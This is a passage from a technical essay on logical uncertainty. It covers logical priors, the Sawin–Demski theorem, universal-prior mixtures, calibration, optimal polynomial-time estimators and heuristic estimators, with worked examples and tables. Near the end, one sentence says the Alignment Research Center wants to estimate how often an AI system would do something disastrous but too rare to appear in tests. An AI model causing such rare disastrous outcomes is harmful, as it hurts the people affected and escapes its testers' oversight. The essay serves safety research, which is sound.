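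If PA doesn't refute a sentence $\varphi$, its limiting price is at least $C\,2^{-\kappa}$, where $C$ is a positive constant and $\kappa$, the complexity of $\varphi$, is about the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. But $C$ varies from one logical inductor to another and can be arbitrarily small. If PA leaves the twin prime conjecture open, one logical inductor can approach a price of 0.999 for it and another a price of 0.001, and no efficient trader can exploit either of them.

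## Choosing prior probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent with unlimited computing power could be fully coherent, but it would still have to choose between those prices. By Gaifman's theorem, this amounts to choosing how to spread probability over the models of PA, and every way of doing so is coherent.

One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to list the properties any reasonable prior should have and see which priors satisfy them. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* records four such properties that a MIRI workshop settled on in December 2013. A program should be able to compute the prior for any finite set of sentences. As the set grows, the probabilities should approach a limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences are added. A sentence of length $\ell$ should get a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$ unless it is logically refutable.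 Someone who learns that 90% of a long list of statements are true should assign a probability of about 0.9 to each of them, unless logical constraints require otherwise.

### Demski's random theories

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, defined a prior in 2012 by describing how to build a theory at random.

1. Start with no sentences, or with axioms that one already accepts.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely to come up.
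3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Return to step 2, and go on forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. The process eventually draws every sentence and keeps it unless the sentences already kept contradict it. In that case, they imply its negation, which the process eventually draws and keeps. The finished theory therefore contains each sentence or its negation, and the probabilities are coherent.

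For example, let A and B be conjectures that cannot both be true, and suppose the process can draw only A, B and their negations. A is short, so A and not-A each come up 40% of the time. B is longer, so B and not-B each come up 10% of the time.

| First draw | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | B is false |
| not-A | 0.4 | B is true or false with equal chance |
| B | 0.1 | A is false |
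| not-B | 0.1 | A is true or false with equal chance |

A gets a probability of 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 and B gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30, which leaves 0.25 for neither. Maximum entropy would give each of the three cases 1/3.

No program can carry out step 3 exactly, because no program can decide in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates it by building many random theories, spending a limited time searching each for contradictions, and dropping a sentence when the search finds one. Each theory gets a longer search than the last, and the proportion of theories that contain A approaches A's prior probability.

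### Infinitely many axioms

Starting with no axioms causes a problem for arithmetic. PA's principle of induction is an infinite list of axioms, one for each property that the language can express. Each axiom states that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. According to Soares, Demski's prior treats these axioms independently, so the probability that all of them are true is zero. If each had an independent 0.99 chance of being true, the chance that the first thousand were all true would be about 1 in 23,000, and including more axioms would bring it closer to zero.

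A reasoner with this prior can't calculate the probability of a sentence given PA, because it would be zero divided by zero. One can avoid this by starting the process with PA, but the reasoner still couldn't learn to accept another infinite list of axioms.

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues draw programs instead of sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with the sentences already kept. Some program of $k$ bits prints all the axioms of PA, so PA gets a probability of at least $2^{-k}$, which is tiny but enough to condition on. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* says the key advance over Demski's version is that an infinite list can get a positive probability.

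Whether the advance is needed depends on the language. Demski's language has infinitely many spare predicate symbols, and one of them can stand for "is a true sentence of arithmetic". A single long sentence can then state the basic facts of arithmetic, give the rules for this predicate, and add that every induction axiom is true. That sentence implies all of PA, and the process has a small chance of drawing it first. So Soares's objection applies only if the language is limited to the symbols of arithmetic.

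### Open-mindedness and learning from instances

Hutter, Ng and colleagues consider two further conditions in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). The first, which they call the strong Cournot principle, is that every sentence with a model should have a probability above zero. They propose this form of non-dogmatism because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero by Bayes' rule. Demski's prior satisfies the principle, since any consistent sentence might be the first one drawn.

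The second is the *Gaifman condition*, which links a universal claim to its instances:

$$P(\forall n\,\psi(n))=\lim_{N\to\infty}P(\psi(0)\wedge\psi(1)\wedge\dots\wedge\psi(N)).$$

The Gaifman condition lets a reasoner learn general laws. Suppose the claim that all ravens are black has a prior probability of 0.02. After the reasoner observes $N$ black ravens, the claim's probability is 0.02 divided by the prior probability that the first $N$ ravens are all black. Under the Gaifman condition, the divisor falls towards 0.02 as $N$ grows, so the probability of the law rises towards 1. If the divisor fell only to 0.05, the probability of the law would never rise above 0.4.

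The condition also seems natural because saying that all named objects have a property amounts to saying that each of them has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent probabilities automatically satisfy the condition if every object has a name in every model considered.

In arithmetic, however, the two conditions conflict. Consider the sentence "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". If PA is consistent, checking any number shows that it encodes no such proof, so every instance is refutable and has probability 0. The Gaifman condition then gives the whole sentence probability 0. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't refute the sentence, so open-mindedness requires a probability above 0.

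Hutter and colleagues therefore weaken the first condition so that it applies only to sentences that are true in some model where names are enough to tell things apart. They show that priors meeting this version and the Gaifman condition exist and allow learning in the limit. This is a good solution for ravens, but in arithmetic the only coherent assignment that meets the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the truths about the ordinary numbers, so no program can even approach this assignment in the limit.

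Gaifman and Snir, who worked with priors of this kind, accepted that result. They required only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that those sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers. Such a prior can describe someone unsure about swans, but not someone unsure whether a sixth Fermat prime exists.

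### The Sawin–Demski theorem

A more modest demand is that a reasoner should become certain of every true *Π₁ sentence*, which is a sentence stating that every number has some property that a finite calculation can check. Goldbach's conjecture is one, and so is the claim that there is no sixth Fermat prime. A *Π₂ sentence* states that for every number $m$ there is a number $n$ such that $m$ and $n$ have some relation that a finite calculation can check. The twin prime conjecture is an example, because it states that for every $m$ there is a larger $n$ such that $n$ and $n+2$ are both prime. A single counterexample refutes a Π₁ sentence, but there may be no finite calculation that proves or refutes a Π₂ sentence.

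Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if a program's probabilities converge to 1 on every true Π₁ sentence and have some plausible coherence properties, the program must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences. MIRI released their report the following year.

A self-referential sentence shows why. Let $P_n(\varphi)$ be the program's probability for $\varphi$ on day $n$, and let $G$ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to

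"for every $k\ge1$ there is a day $n>k$ on which $P_n(G)<1/k$."

This is a Π₂ sentence, because anyone can run the program and check its probability on a given day.

- Suppose $G$ is false. Then there is some $k$ such that the probability of $G$ is at least $1/k$ on every day after day $k$. That fact is itself a true Π₁ sentence, so its probability tends to 1. It contradicts $G$, so the probability of $G$ must tend to 0, which is impossible if it stays at or above $1/k$.
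- So $G$ is true. The probability of $G$ therefore comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, and if it converges, its limit is 0.

A program that ends up assigning probability 0 to $G$ has ruled out a true statement, and updating on later evidence by Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability. This is worse than assigning 0 to "PA is inconsistent", which is presumably false.

If the probabilities must also converge on every sentence and be coherent in the limit, no program can meet the demand. Suppose one did, and suppose each sentence has a verdict that starts as "yes", changes to "no" when the sentence's probability falls below 1/3, and changes back to "yes" when it rises above 2/3. Since the probabilities converge, each verdict changes only finitely often. Now let $D$ be a sentence equivalent to "the final verdict on $D$ is no". If the verdict on $D$ is "no" from some day on, that is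 a Π₁ fact that implies $D$, so the probability of $D$ must tend to 1 and the final verdict must be "yes". If the verdict is "yes" from some day on, the probability must tend to 0 by the same reasoning, and the final verdict must be "no". Both cases are contradictory.

For coherent assignments over PA, the conditions combine as follows.

| Condition added to coherence | Can a program approach such an assignment? |
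|---|---|
| Every sentence consistent with PA has a probability above 0 | Yes, for example Demski's prior or the limit of a logical inductor |
| Every true Π₁ sentence has probability 1 | No |
| The Gaifman condition | No, because only truth itself qualifies |
| The first condition and the Gaifman condition | No such assignment exists |

Anyone who wants a prior that a program can approach must therefore give up certainty about some true Π₁ sentences. Demski admits that under his prior, the probability of a claim doesn't approach 1 as more and more of its instances are observed. He says this fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases. If PA can't rule out a sixth Fermat prime, his prior assigns some probability to the models that contain one. No program can set all such probabilities to 0 and still converge to coherent probabilities.

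The first row leaves infinitely many priors, and Hahn's list doesn't reduce them to one either. A defender of a particular prior can still argue that the choice among them matters little.

### The case for mixtures

That argument is strong in ordinary prediction. Measure each prediction by its *log loss*, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/4 costs 2. Now take a mixture $M=\sum_i w_iP_i$ of several hypotheses $P_i$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. For any sequence of results $x$, $M(x)\ge w_iP_i(x)$, so

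$$-\log_2M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2P_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

If a hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-10}$, the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's total loss by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that is at most 0.00001 bits per prediction.

Solomonoff's *universal prior* is a mixture of all programs that produce sequences of bits, with more weight on shorter programs. Changing the programming language changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, so two universal priors can differ in total loss only by a constant. People can therefore disagree about the weights and still predict almost equally well in the long run. If mathematics were a sequence of bits, one for each sentence, the same argument might defend the choice of a logical prior.

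Demski had considered this idea and seen two problems with it. The universal prior isn't built to treat the bits as sentences, so even after being conditioned on A, it may give some probability to not-A being true. It also consists of programs that print their bits in order, whereas proofs of the numbered sentences turn up in no particular order.

### A retracted proposal

cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, doubted that these problems were real. The proposal was to number the sentences of arithmetic and search through all proofs in order of length. Whenever the search proves sentence number $N$, one updates the prior on the $N$th bit being 1, and whenever it refutes the sentence, on the bit being 0. cousin_it expected the prior to pick up every computable regularity in the bits, such as the rule that B is provable whenever A and "A implies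 B" are, and so to run far ahead of the proof search.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who commented on the post, asked which theorem supported this. One version of Solomonoff's method was known to learn to predict regular subsequences, such as a sequence in which every second bit is 1, but that result did not cover relations between bits in general. If bit $i$ is predictably equal to a later bit $j$, the method will predict bit $j$ correctly after seeing all the bits before it. But nobody had proved that it gives the two bits the same probability while both are still unknown. This is a serious gap for mathematics, because reasoning about two open conjectures requires probabilities that are consistent with the relations between them. cousin_it agreed and retracted the claim.

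Wei Dai raised a different objection, based on a short program that searches through all proofs of up to $10^{100}$ characters. The program prints 1 for each sentence it proves, 0 for each it refutes, and the result of a coin toss for every other sentence. The prior receives only bits that a proof search has settled, so this program predicts every one correctly for as long as anyone could run the search.

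Suppose the brute-force program is 1,000 bits long, and a more sophisticated program gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 each time. The sophisticated program loses about 0.0145 bits per sentence, or 1,450 bits after 100,000 sentences. By then, the brute-force program has at least $2^{450}$ times as much weight, even if the other program started with almost all of it. The reasoner ends up with the probabilities of a program that nobody could run. If a digit of pi is too far out to be settled by a proof of that length, the brute-force program assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the digit's ten possible values, and these probabilities add up to 5.

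None of this violates the mixture bound, because the mixture still does almost as well as the brute-force program on the sentences it sees. But those sentences have short proofs, and the reasoner wanted probabilities for sentences that don't.

cousin_it suggested replacing the universal prior with one that also favours fast programs. Charlie Steiner replied that speed alone would favour a long table of stored answers, so one would have to trade length against time. The usual compromise adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, but the choice of that formula then needs a defence of its own.

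### A mixture that sees only zeros

After the retraction, cousin_it gave a small example of how a mixture can fail to learn a pattern. The mixture gives weight 1/2 to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd-numbered bits are coin tosses. Under the second, all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the even-numbered bits are coin tosses. The actual sequence is all zeros.

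The bits are numbered from 1, so the first bit is odd-numbered. The first hypothesis gave it a 1/2 probability of being 0, and the second gave it a probability of 1. The weights change from 1:1 to 1:2, so the first hypothesis now has 1/3 of the total weight. The second bit is even-numbered, so the second hypothesis loses half its weight and the two are equal again.

| Zeros seen | Credence in "all even bits are 0" | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
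|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The credence alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever. Even after a million and one zeros, the mixture assigns a probability of 1/3 that the next bit, which is even-numbered, will be 1. Yet its total loss never exceeds that of its better hypothesis by more than 1 bit. After 20 zeros, for instance, the mixture and both hypotheses have each lost exactly 10 bits.

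The obvious fix is to add the hypothesis that all bits are 0. Even with a starting weight of $2^{-10}$, it would outweigh each of the others by about two thousand to one after 40 zeros. The universal prior already includes this hypothesis, so the example doesn't show that the universal prior fails. cousin_it would have been surprised if the universal prior failed this way with computable hypotheses, but had no proof that it couldn't.

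Scott Garrabrant answered that the repair isn't available in mathematics, because no program is right about every sentence. He considered a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits no program can predict. If the mixture also contains a hypothesis that happens to predict the odd bits correctly, that hypothesis gains about 1 bit over its rivals on each of them and so builds up weight. It can then give the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0, and lose about 3.3 bits when the bit turns out to be 1. It makes up the loss over four more odd bits and can then do the same again, so the mixture never settles on the even bits all being 1. Garrabrant objects to Bayesian mixtures only where the prior gives the actual world a probability of zero, but a mixture of programs does this when applied to the whole of arithmetic. Logical induction avoids the problem by letting a trader that can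 predict only the even bits bet on those alone.

### Language, weights and order

The mixture bound doesn't help with a sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove, because no result ever corrects the starting weights. Demski's prior gave A 0.45 and B 0.30 only because A was shorter. In a language with a short symbol for B and a long expression for A, the two probabilities would be swapped, although the conjectures would mean the same thing.

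Hahn describes a worse effect of the same kind, which Paul Christiano had pointed out. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90 of 100 unrelated statements are true. Demski's process tosses a fair coin for each statement it draws, so after about 20 draws it has usually made ten statements false and must make all the others true. Short statements tend to be drawn first, so they end up with probabilities near 0.5 and long ones with probabilities near 1. Anyone without further information would give each statement 0.9. Renumbering the statements would change which ones were doubtful, so the prior fails the fourth property on Hahn's list.

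Drawing programs instead of sentences doesn't solve this problem. *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* considers adding the results of a biased coin as axioms. Suppose 90 of 100 tosses are heads. A program that guesses every toss at random, with the correct 90% chance of heads, has a probability of about $8\times10^{-15}$ of matching the whole record, and the process discards it if it doesn't match. Programs that rarely guess survive far more often, so they dominate the prior, and they carry no information about the coin.

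One could try to avoid choosing weights by adding a further principle. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes the probabilities that would score best if an adversary chose the model. But there are infinitely many sentences, and their total score stays finite only if most of them count for very little, so someone still has to decide how much each sentence counts. The post ranks its proposal below Demski's prior.

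The order in which theorems arrive also matters for any reasoner that a program can imitate. Let $\varphi$ be an open conjecture, and let $\psi$ be a theorem that the reasoner hasn't recognised as one. The reasoner gives each a probability of 1/2 and, by default, treats them as independent. A teacher announces that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, which is true because $\psi$ is a theorem. The reasoner rules out the case in which $\varphi$ is true and $\psi$ is false, and the probability of $\varphi$ falls to 1/3. Two more announcements of this kind, each with a new theorem, lower it to 1/5 and then 1/9. The teacher can raise it again by announcing that *not*-$\varphi$ implies other theorems.

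*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a teacher can move a computable reasoner's probability up and down as often as they like without saying anything false. The teacher always has more theorems to use, because computable probabilities can't be coherent and so always leave some consequences unrecognised. According to the post, the reasoner might still converge if the proofs arrived in a good order. Its sequel, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, adds that updating on "$\psi$ is provable" instead of on $\psi$ doesn't help, and presents a solution by Sam Eisenstat, which is essentially a modification of Demski's prior. The solution prevents this manipulation, but the starting probability is still just as much a matter of choice.

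### Priors as degrees of caring

On another view, nothing could show a logical prior to be correct, because the prior expresses what someone cares about. This view comes from a puzzle in decision theory. Suppose a very reliable predictor makes an agent an offer that depends on the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid if the digit were even.

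A programmer who gives each case a probability of 1/2 will want the agent to pay, since this policy is worth 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 dollars on average. But if the agent later proves that the digit is even, paying looks like a pure loss, and an agent that updates on the proof will refuse. To get the agent to pay, the programmer has to give it a logical prior that it never revises. The agent then keeps giving half its concern to worlds in which the digit is odd, even after proving that there are none. On this view, the weights in a logical prior measure how much the agent, or whoever built it, cares about each world, including the impossible ones.

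Treating a prior as a measure of how much an agent cares about each world explains why no theorem singles out one prior, since nobody expects a theorem to single out one set of preferences. It also leaves no grounds for criticising a strange prior. Someone who cares only about worlds in which all the late digits of pi are 7 has made no mistake, and an agent built this way may have to make sacrifices for worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5. Nor does this view help the robot naming the last digits of large primes, which gets a cookie only when it names the actual digit, however much it cares about worlds in which the digit is different.

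## Accuracy as the standard for limited predictors

Since the robot wins cookies only for right answers, one could judge its probabilities by how close they are to those answers. The accuracy argument for coherence already uses this standard, but it applies the standard to one outcome at a time, which rules out everything except certainty of the truth for a settled statement. A standard for predictors with limited time has to average accuracy over many statements.

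### Calibration

Calibration, one of the twelve desiderata that Garrabrant and colleagues listed, requires that about 70% of the statements to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 70% be true.

An example from Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, shows how little this requires. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend bets you at 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You win 10 if it is prime and lose 1 if it isn't. You can't test it in your head, but you know that about 1 in $\ln 7614829\approx15.8$ numbers of that size is prime, or 6.3%. You can also see that the number is odd and that neither 3 nor 5 divides it. Each check raises the probability:

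$$6.3\%\times2\times\tfrac32\times\tfrac54\approx24\%.$$

Kosoy rounds the first figure down and gets 22%. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 1/11, or about 9%, so the checks turn a bad bet into a good one. You still lose the bet, because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

Now let three forecasters give probabilities of being prime to random numbers of about this size. The penalty is again the squared error.

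| Forecasts | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 6.3% for every number | 0.059 |
| 0 for multiples of 2, 3 or 5, and 24% for the rest | 0.048 |
| 1 for every prime and 0 for every composite number | 0 |

All three forecasters are calibrated, although the first knows only the base rate and the third knows every answer. A forecaster can also become calibrated by making silly forecasts. If six of the nine statements they gave 70% were true, they can give 70% to "1 + 1 = 2" as well, so that seven of the ten are true.

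Calibration also depends on how the statements are grouped. About 12.6% of the odd numbers are prime, so the first forecaster is too low on odd numbers and too high on even ones. The second forecaster is calibrated on both groups but not on the multiples of 7, none of which is prime. If each group holds a single number, only the third forecaster passes. Calibration on one large group is therefore too weak a standard, while calibration on every possible group requires logical omniscience.

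### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy's solution is to minimise the average penalty only among forecasts that a fast program can make. Suppose someone learns only the last digit of a random number and has to forecast whether the number is prime. Among forecasts based only on that digit, the one with the lowest expected squared error is the fraction of numbers ending in that digit that are prime. We can therefore define the probability that the number is prime, given its last digit, as the forecast with the lowest expected error. Kosoy uses the same definition, but allows any forecast that a polynomial-time program can compute instead of only those that depend on the last digit.

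The definition needs a distribution $D^k$ over questions of each size $k$. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program $P$ is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every polynomial-time rival $Q$,

$$\mathrm{E}_{x\sim D^k}\big[(P(k,x)-f(x))^2\big]\;\le\;\mathrm{E}_{x\sim D^k}\big[(Q(k,x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than $1/k$, $1/k^2$ or any other such power. Kosoy also studies versions with looser error terms, and versions in which the programs get random bits or a short string of stored advice.

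The licence plate is not strictly an example of this. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primes, so an optimal estimator has to give each large number a probability of being prime that is very close to 0 or 1. The 24% suits a person doing mental arithmetic, who can do much less computation than the definition allows.

A better example uses a *one-way function*, which is quick to compute but too slow to reverse. Suppose someone picks a random string of $k$ bits, scrambles it with a one-way function that never gives two strings the same result, and shows you only the result. They then ask whether a certain bit calculated from the original string is 1. The result determines the answer, but if they choose the bit suitably, no fast program can guess it noticeably better than chance, so a constant forecast of 1/2 is optimal. This assumes that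 one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

Kosoy shows that optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are calibrated under some technical conditions. If no $x$ has both of two properties, adding the estimates for the two properties gives a good estimate for whether $x$ has either one. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average.

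Optimal estimators exist for a large class of problems in which a program can generate random questions together with answers that are correct on average. The scrambled string belongs to this class because whoever picks the string can calculate the bit before scrambling it. Under a version of the definition with a looser error term, Kosoy's estimator generates many such pairs, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and answers the real question with the program that had the lowest squared error. This is close to Wei Dai's suggestion to try various methods and see what works, but it comes with a proof that the chosen program will be about as good as any fast method.

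Other problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as "does the $10^k$th prime end in 7?" For each $k$, either the program that always answers 0 or the program that always answers 1 has a penalty of 0. An optimal program's penalty must therefore be at most $\varepsilon(k)$, which requires it to determine the answers. A forecast of 1/4, which a logical inductor would approach if the digits have no usable pattern, is not optimal here. It might be optimal if the position of the prime were drawn at random from all $k$-digit numbers, since the average would then cover many primes.

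### Where the questions come from

In Kosoy's story, the friend is no better than you at arithmetic and has probably never seen the car before. These details matter because they make the plate a random number. Suppose instead that the friend picked the number from a list in which a quarter of the entries are random numbers that pass the checks for 2, 3 and 5, and the rest are composite numbers that pass them. Although the digits are the same, the best estimate of the probability that the number is prime is now a quarter of 24%, or 6%, and you should refuse the bet.

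Choosing the distribution is therefore much like choosing a logical prior. Two people who choose differently can reach different probabilities for the same sentence, and both can be optimal. But a logical prior assigns weight to candidate answers, most of which may be impossible, whereas Kosoy's distribution assigns weight only to questions. Evidence can also show that a distribution is wrong, because anyone can observe which questions come up, for example by recording the licence plates of passing cars.

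Nobody can do this for the twin prime conjecture without first deciding which other questions it belongs with. Kosoy doubts that such sentences have meaningful probabilities, partly because nobody may ever settle a bet on them, and gives the example of "there are no odd perfect numbers". (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors.)

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians do make estimates about single conjectures. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to state the rule behind many of these estimates. If you have probabilities for A and B but know of no connection between them, multiply:

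$$P(A\wedge B)\approx P(A)\,P(B).$$

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" credits Terence Tao, the mathematician, with the rule that you treat quantities as independent until an argument reveals a connection, and then revise the estimate. The paper proposes a program that applies this rule, called a *heuristic estimator*, which would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. A proof checker is similar, but it gives no result until someone supplies a complete proof.

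Their main example is the number of twin primes. If "$t$ is prime" and "$t+2$ is prime" were independent, each with probability about $1/\ln t$, both would be true for about 1 in $\ln^2t$ numbers near $t$. Summing $1/\ln^2t$ from 2 to one million gives about 6,247 pairs. Christiano and colleagues use the simpler formula $N/\ln^2N$, which applies the density at one million to the whole range and gives only 5,239.

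The two events are connected, though. If $t$ is an odd prime, $t+2$ is odd too. Independence would make both numbers odd a quarter of the time, but they are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Independence also gives a chance of $(2/3)^2=4/9$ that neither number is a multiple of 3. This happens for only one of the three possible remainders of $t$, so the estimate should be multiplied by $(1/3)/(4/9)=3/4$. For any larger prime $p$, the factor is $(1-2/p)/(1-1/p)^2$.

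| Connections taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,494 |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,541 |
| By all primes | 8,248 |

The actual number is 8,169, so the last estimate is about 1% too high. A conjecture by G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood implies that the density needs no further correction in the long run.

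The first correction, doubling the estimate, is valid but makes it less accurate. The original figure was 1,922 too low, and the doubled figure is 4,325 too high. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't require every good argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth.

They say an estimate can fail by chance or because someone finds a connection that nobody had noticed. The simple rule predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but by chance there are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one number in each such pair is even. The rule also gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, which allows for chance but not for an overlooked connection.

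A logical inductor wouldn't respond to the argument about twin primes at first. Christiano and colleagues expect that it would learn to rely on such arguments after many successes. They want an estimator that accepts the argument based on its content, before such arguments have a track record.

### Requirements that conflict

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have:

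- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of $aX+bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$.
- A proof that a quantity is not negative can be turned into an argument that keeps its estimate from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects $X$ and $Y$, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their estimates.

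They knew of no estimator with all six. A natural attempt, taking the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds, can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ equals 1, but the midpoint rule estimates each as 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2. Their own best attempt, which estimated the chance that a logical circuit outputs 1, often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

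The last fault may be hard to avoid. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that no polynomial-time estimator for circuits can be linear, respect proofs and always give estimates between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. If P = PP, a fast program could tell whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. Without any calculation, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 90. The sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. After all twenty calculations it is 78, the true sum. Before any of them,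 the estimator's guess about its own later estimate should be 90. If $G(Y\mid\Pi)$ is the estimate of $Y$ given the arguments $\Pi$, and $\Pi'$ is a part of $\Pi$, then

$$G\big(G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=G(Y\mid\Pi').$$

They call this *iterated estimation*. It resembles the balance between present and later prices in the updating argument for relative coherence. However, an estimator might satisfy the equation just by recognising questions about its own output and copying its present answer. The equation is also of little use for finding an estimator, because one must already have the estimator's code to know what the equation requires.

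The authors therefore tried an external test, which requires a distribution over quantities $Y$. Given some other number $X$ that one can compute, an estimator $f$ is *X-accurate* if

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(Y-f(Y))\,X\big]=0.$$

If this condition fails, adding some multiple of $X$ to the estimate would lower its expected squared error. When $X$ is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the forecasts must be right on average among the odd numbers. So each $X$ works like a group in a calibration test. One of Kosoy's definitions uses nearly the same formula and applies it to every $X$ that a fast program can compute, whereas Christiano and colleagues apply it only to those that the arguments supply.

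Even this standard was too demanding in their two test cases. The first was estimating the average product of many correlated random quantities. Each argument adds up some of the terms in a very long formula, and the estimator has to combine two such partial sums. Regression gives the right weights for the two sums, but computing the quantities it needs is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The authors conjecture that no other efficient method combines the sums accurately. An approximate version works if the arguments don't overlap too much.

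The second case was the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the entries, and adds up the products over all such choices. Regression easily combines three estimates of the permanent, based on the row totals, the column totals and the overall total. But for a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight zeros, the regression gives about −0.0025. The true value is 0, and a table without negative entries can never have a negative permanent. Another formula, the row estimate times the column estimate divided by the overall estimate, never goes negative on tables without negative entries, but it fails the accuracy conditions.

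Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy over a distribution can't replace iterated estimation. Their main objection was that the choice of distribution is "seemingly arbitrary", and they had no other formal property to propose. They also left open how to handle selectively chosen arguments. In the square root example, revealing only the digits for $\sqrt{101}$ and $\sqrt{104}$ (5 and 9) raises the estimate to 95, although the true sum is 78.

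### Competing with sampling

Most researchers in this line of work are at the Alignment Research Center, which wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something disastrous but too rare to show up in tests. Its later work has a narrower goal. According to the summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, the new conjecture is that the structure of a computation can be used to estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well.

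Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove a case of this for simple neural networks with random weights. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs, which sampling does by running many inputs through the network and averaging the results. Without running any inputs through the network, their algorithm calculates how each layer changes the mean and spread of the inputs, and tracks finer details of the distribution when it needs more precision. For a network with $n$ units per layer, sampling reaches an average squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$, if the depth is fixed, the required error is small enough and the units compute polynomials. In experiments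 on a more common type of network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, some estimates beat sampling by a factor of more than 100.

This success depends on a distribution over questions, because Wu and colleagues average the squared error over the random weights. The distribution is a standard way of setting up a network before training, so it isn't arbitrary. The algorithm also has to beat only sampling, whereas an optimal estimator in Kosoy's sense has to match every fast program. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random, and it gives no method for combining arbitrary arguments about arithmetic.

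### Judging one number today

Suppose someone checks only that 7614829 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and then gives "7614829 is prime" a probability of 0.9. Whether this is a mistake depends on which standard we use.

| Standard | Verdict on 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Dominance over logically possible outcomes | Wrong, as is every number except 0 |
| Coherence relative to what the person has worked out | Allowed, if "7614829 is composite" gets 0.1 |
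| Logical induction | Allowed on any given day |
| A program that approaches a coherent logical prior | Allowed until it finds the factors |
| Calibration | Allowed, because one forecast has no frequency |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimation | Allowed, because the definition restricts only averages in the limit |
| Presumption of independence, given the three checks | Wrong, because the estimate is 0.24 |

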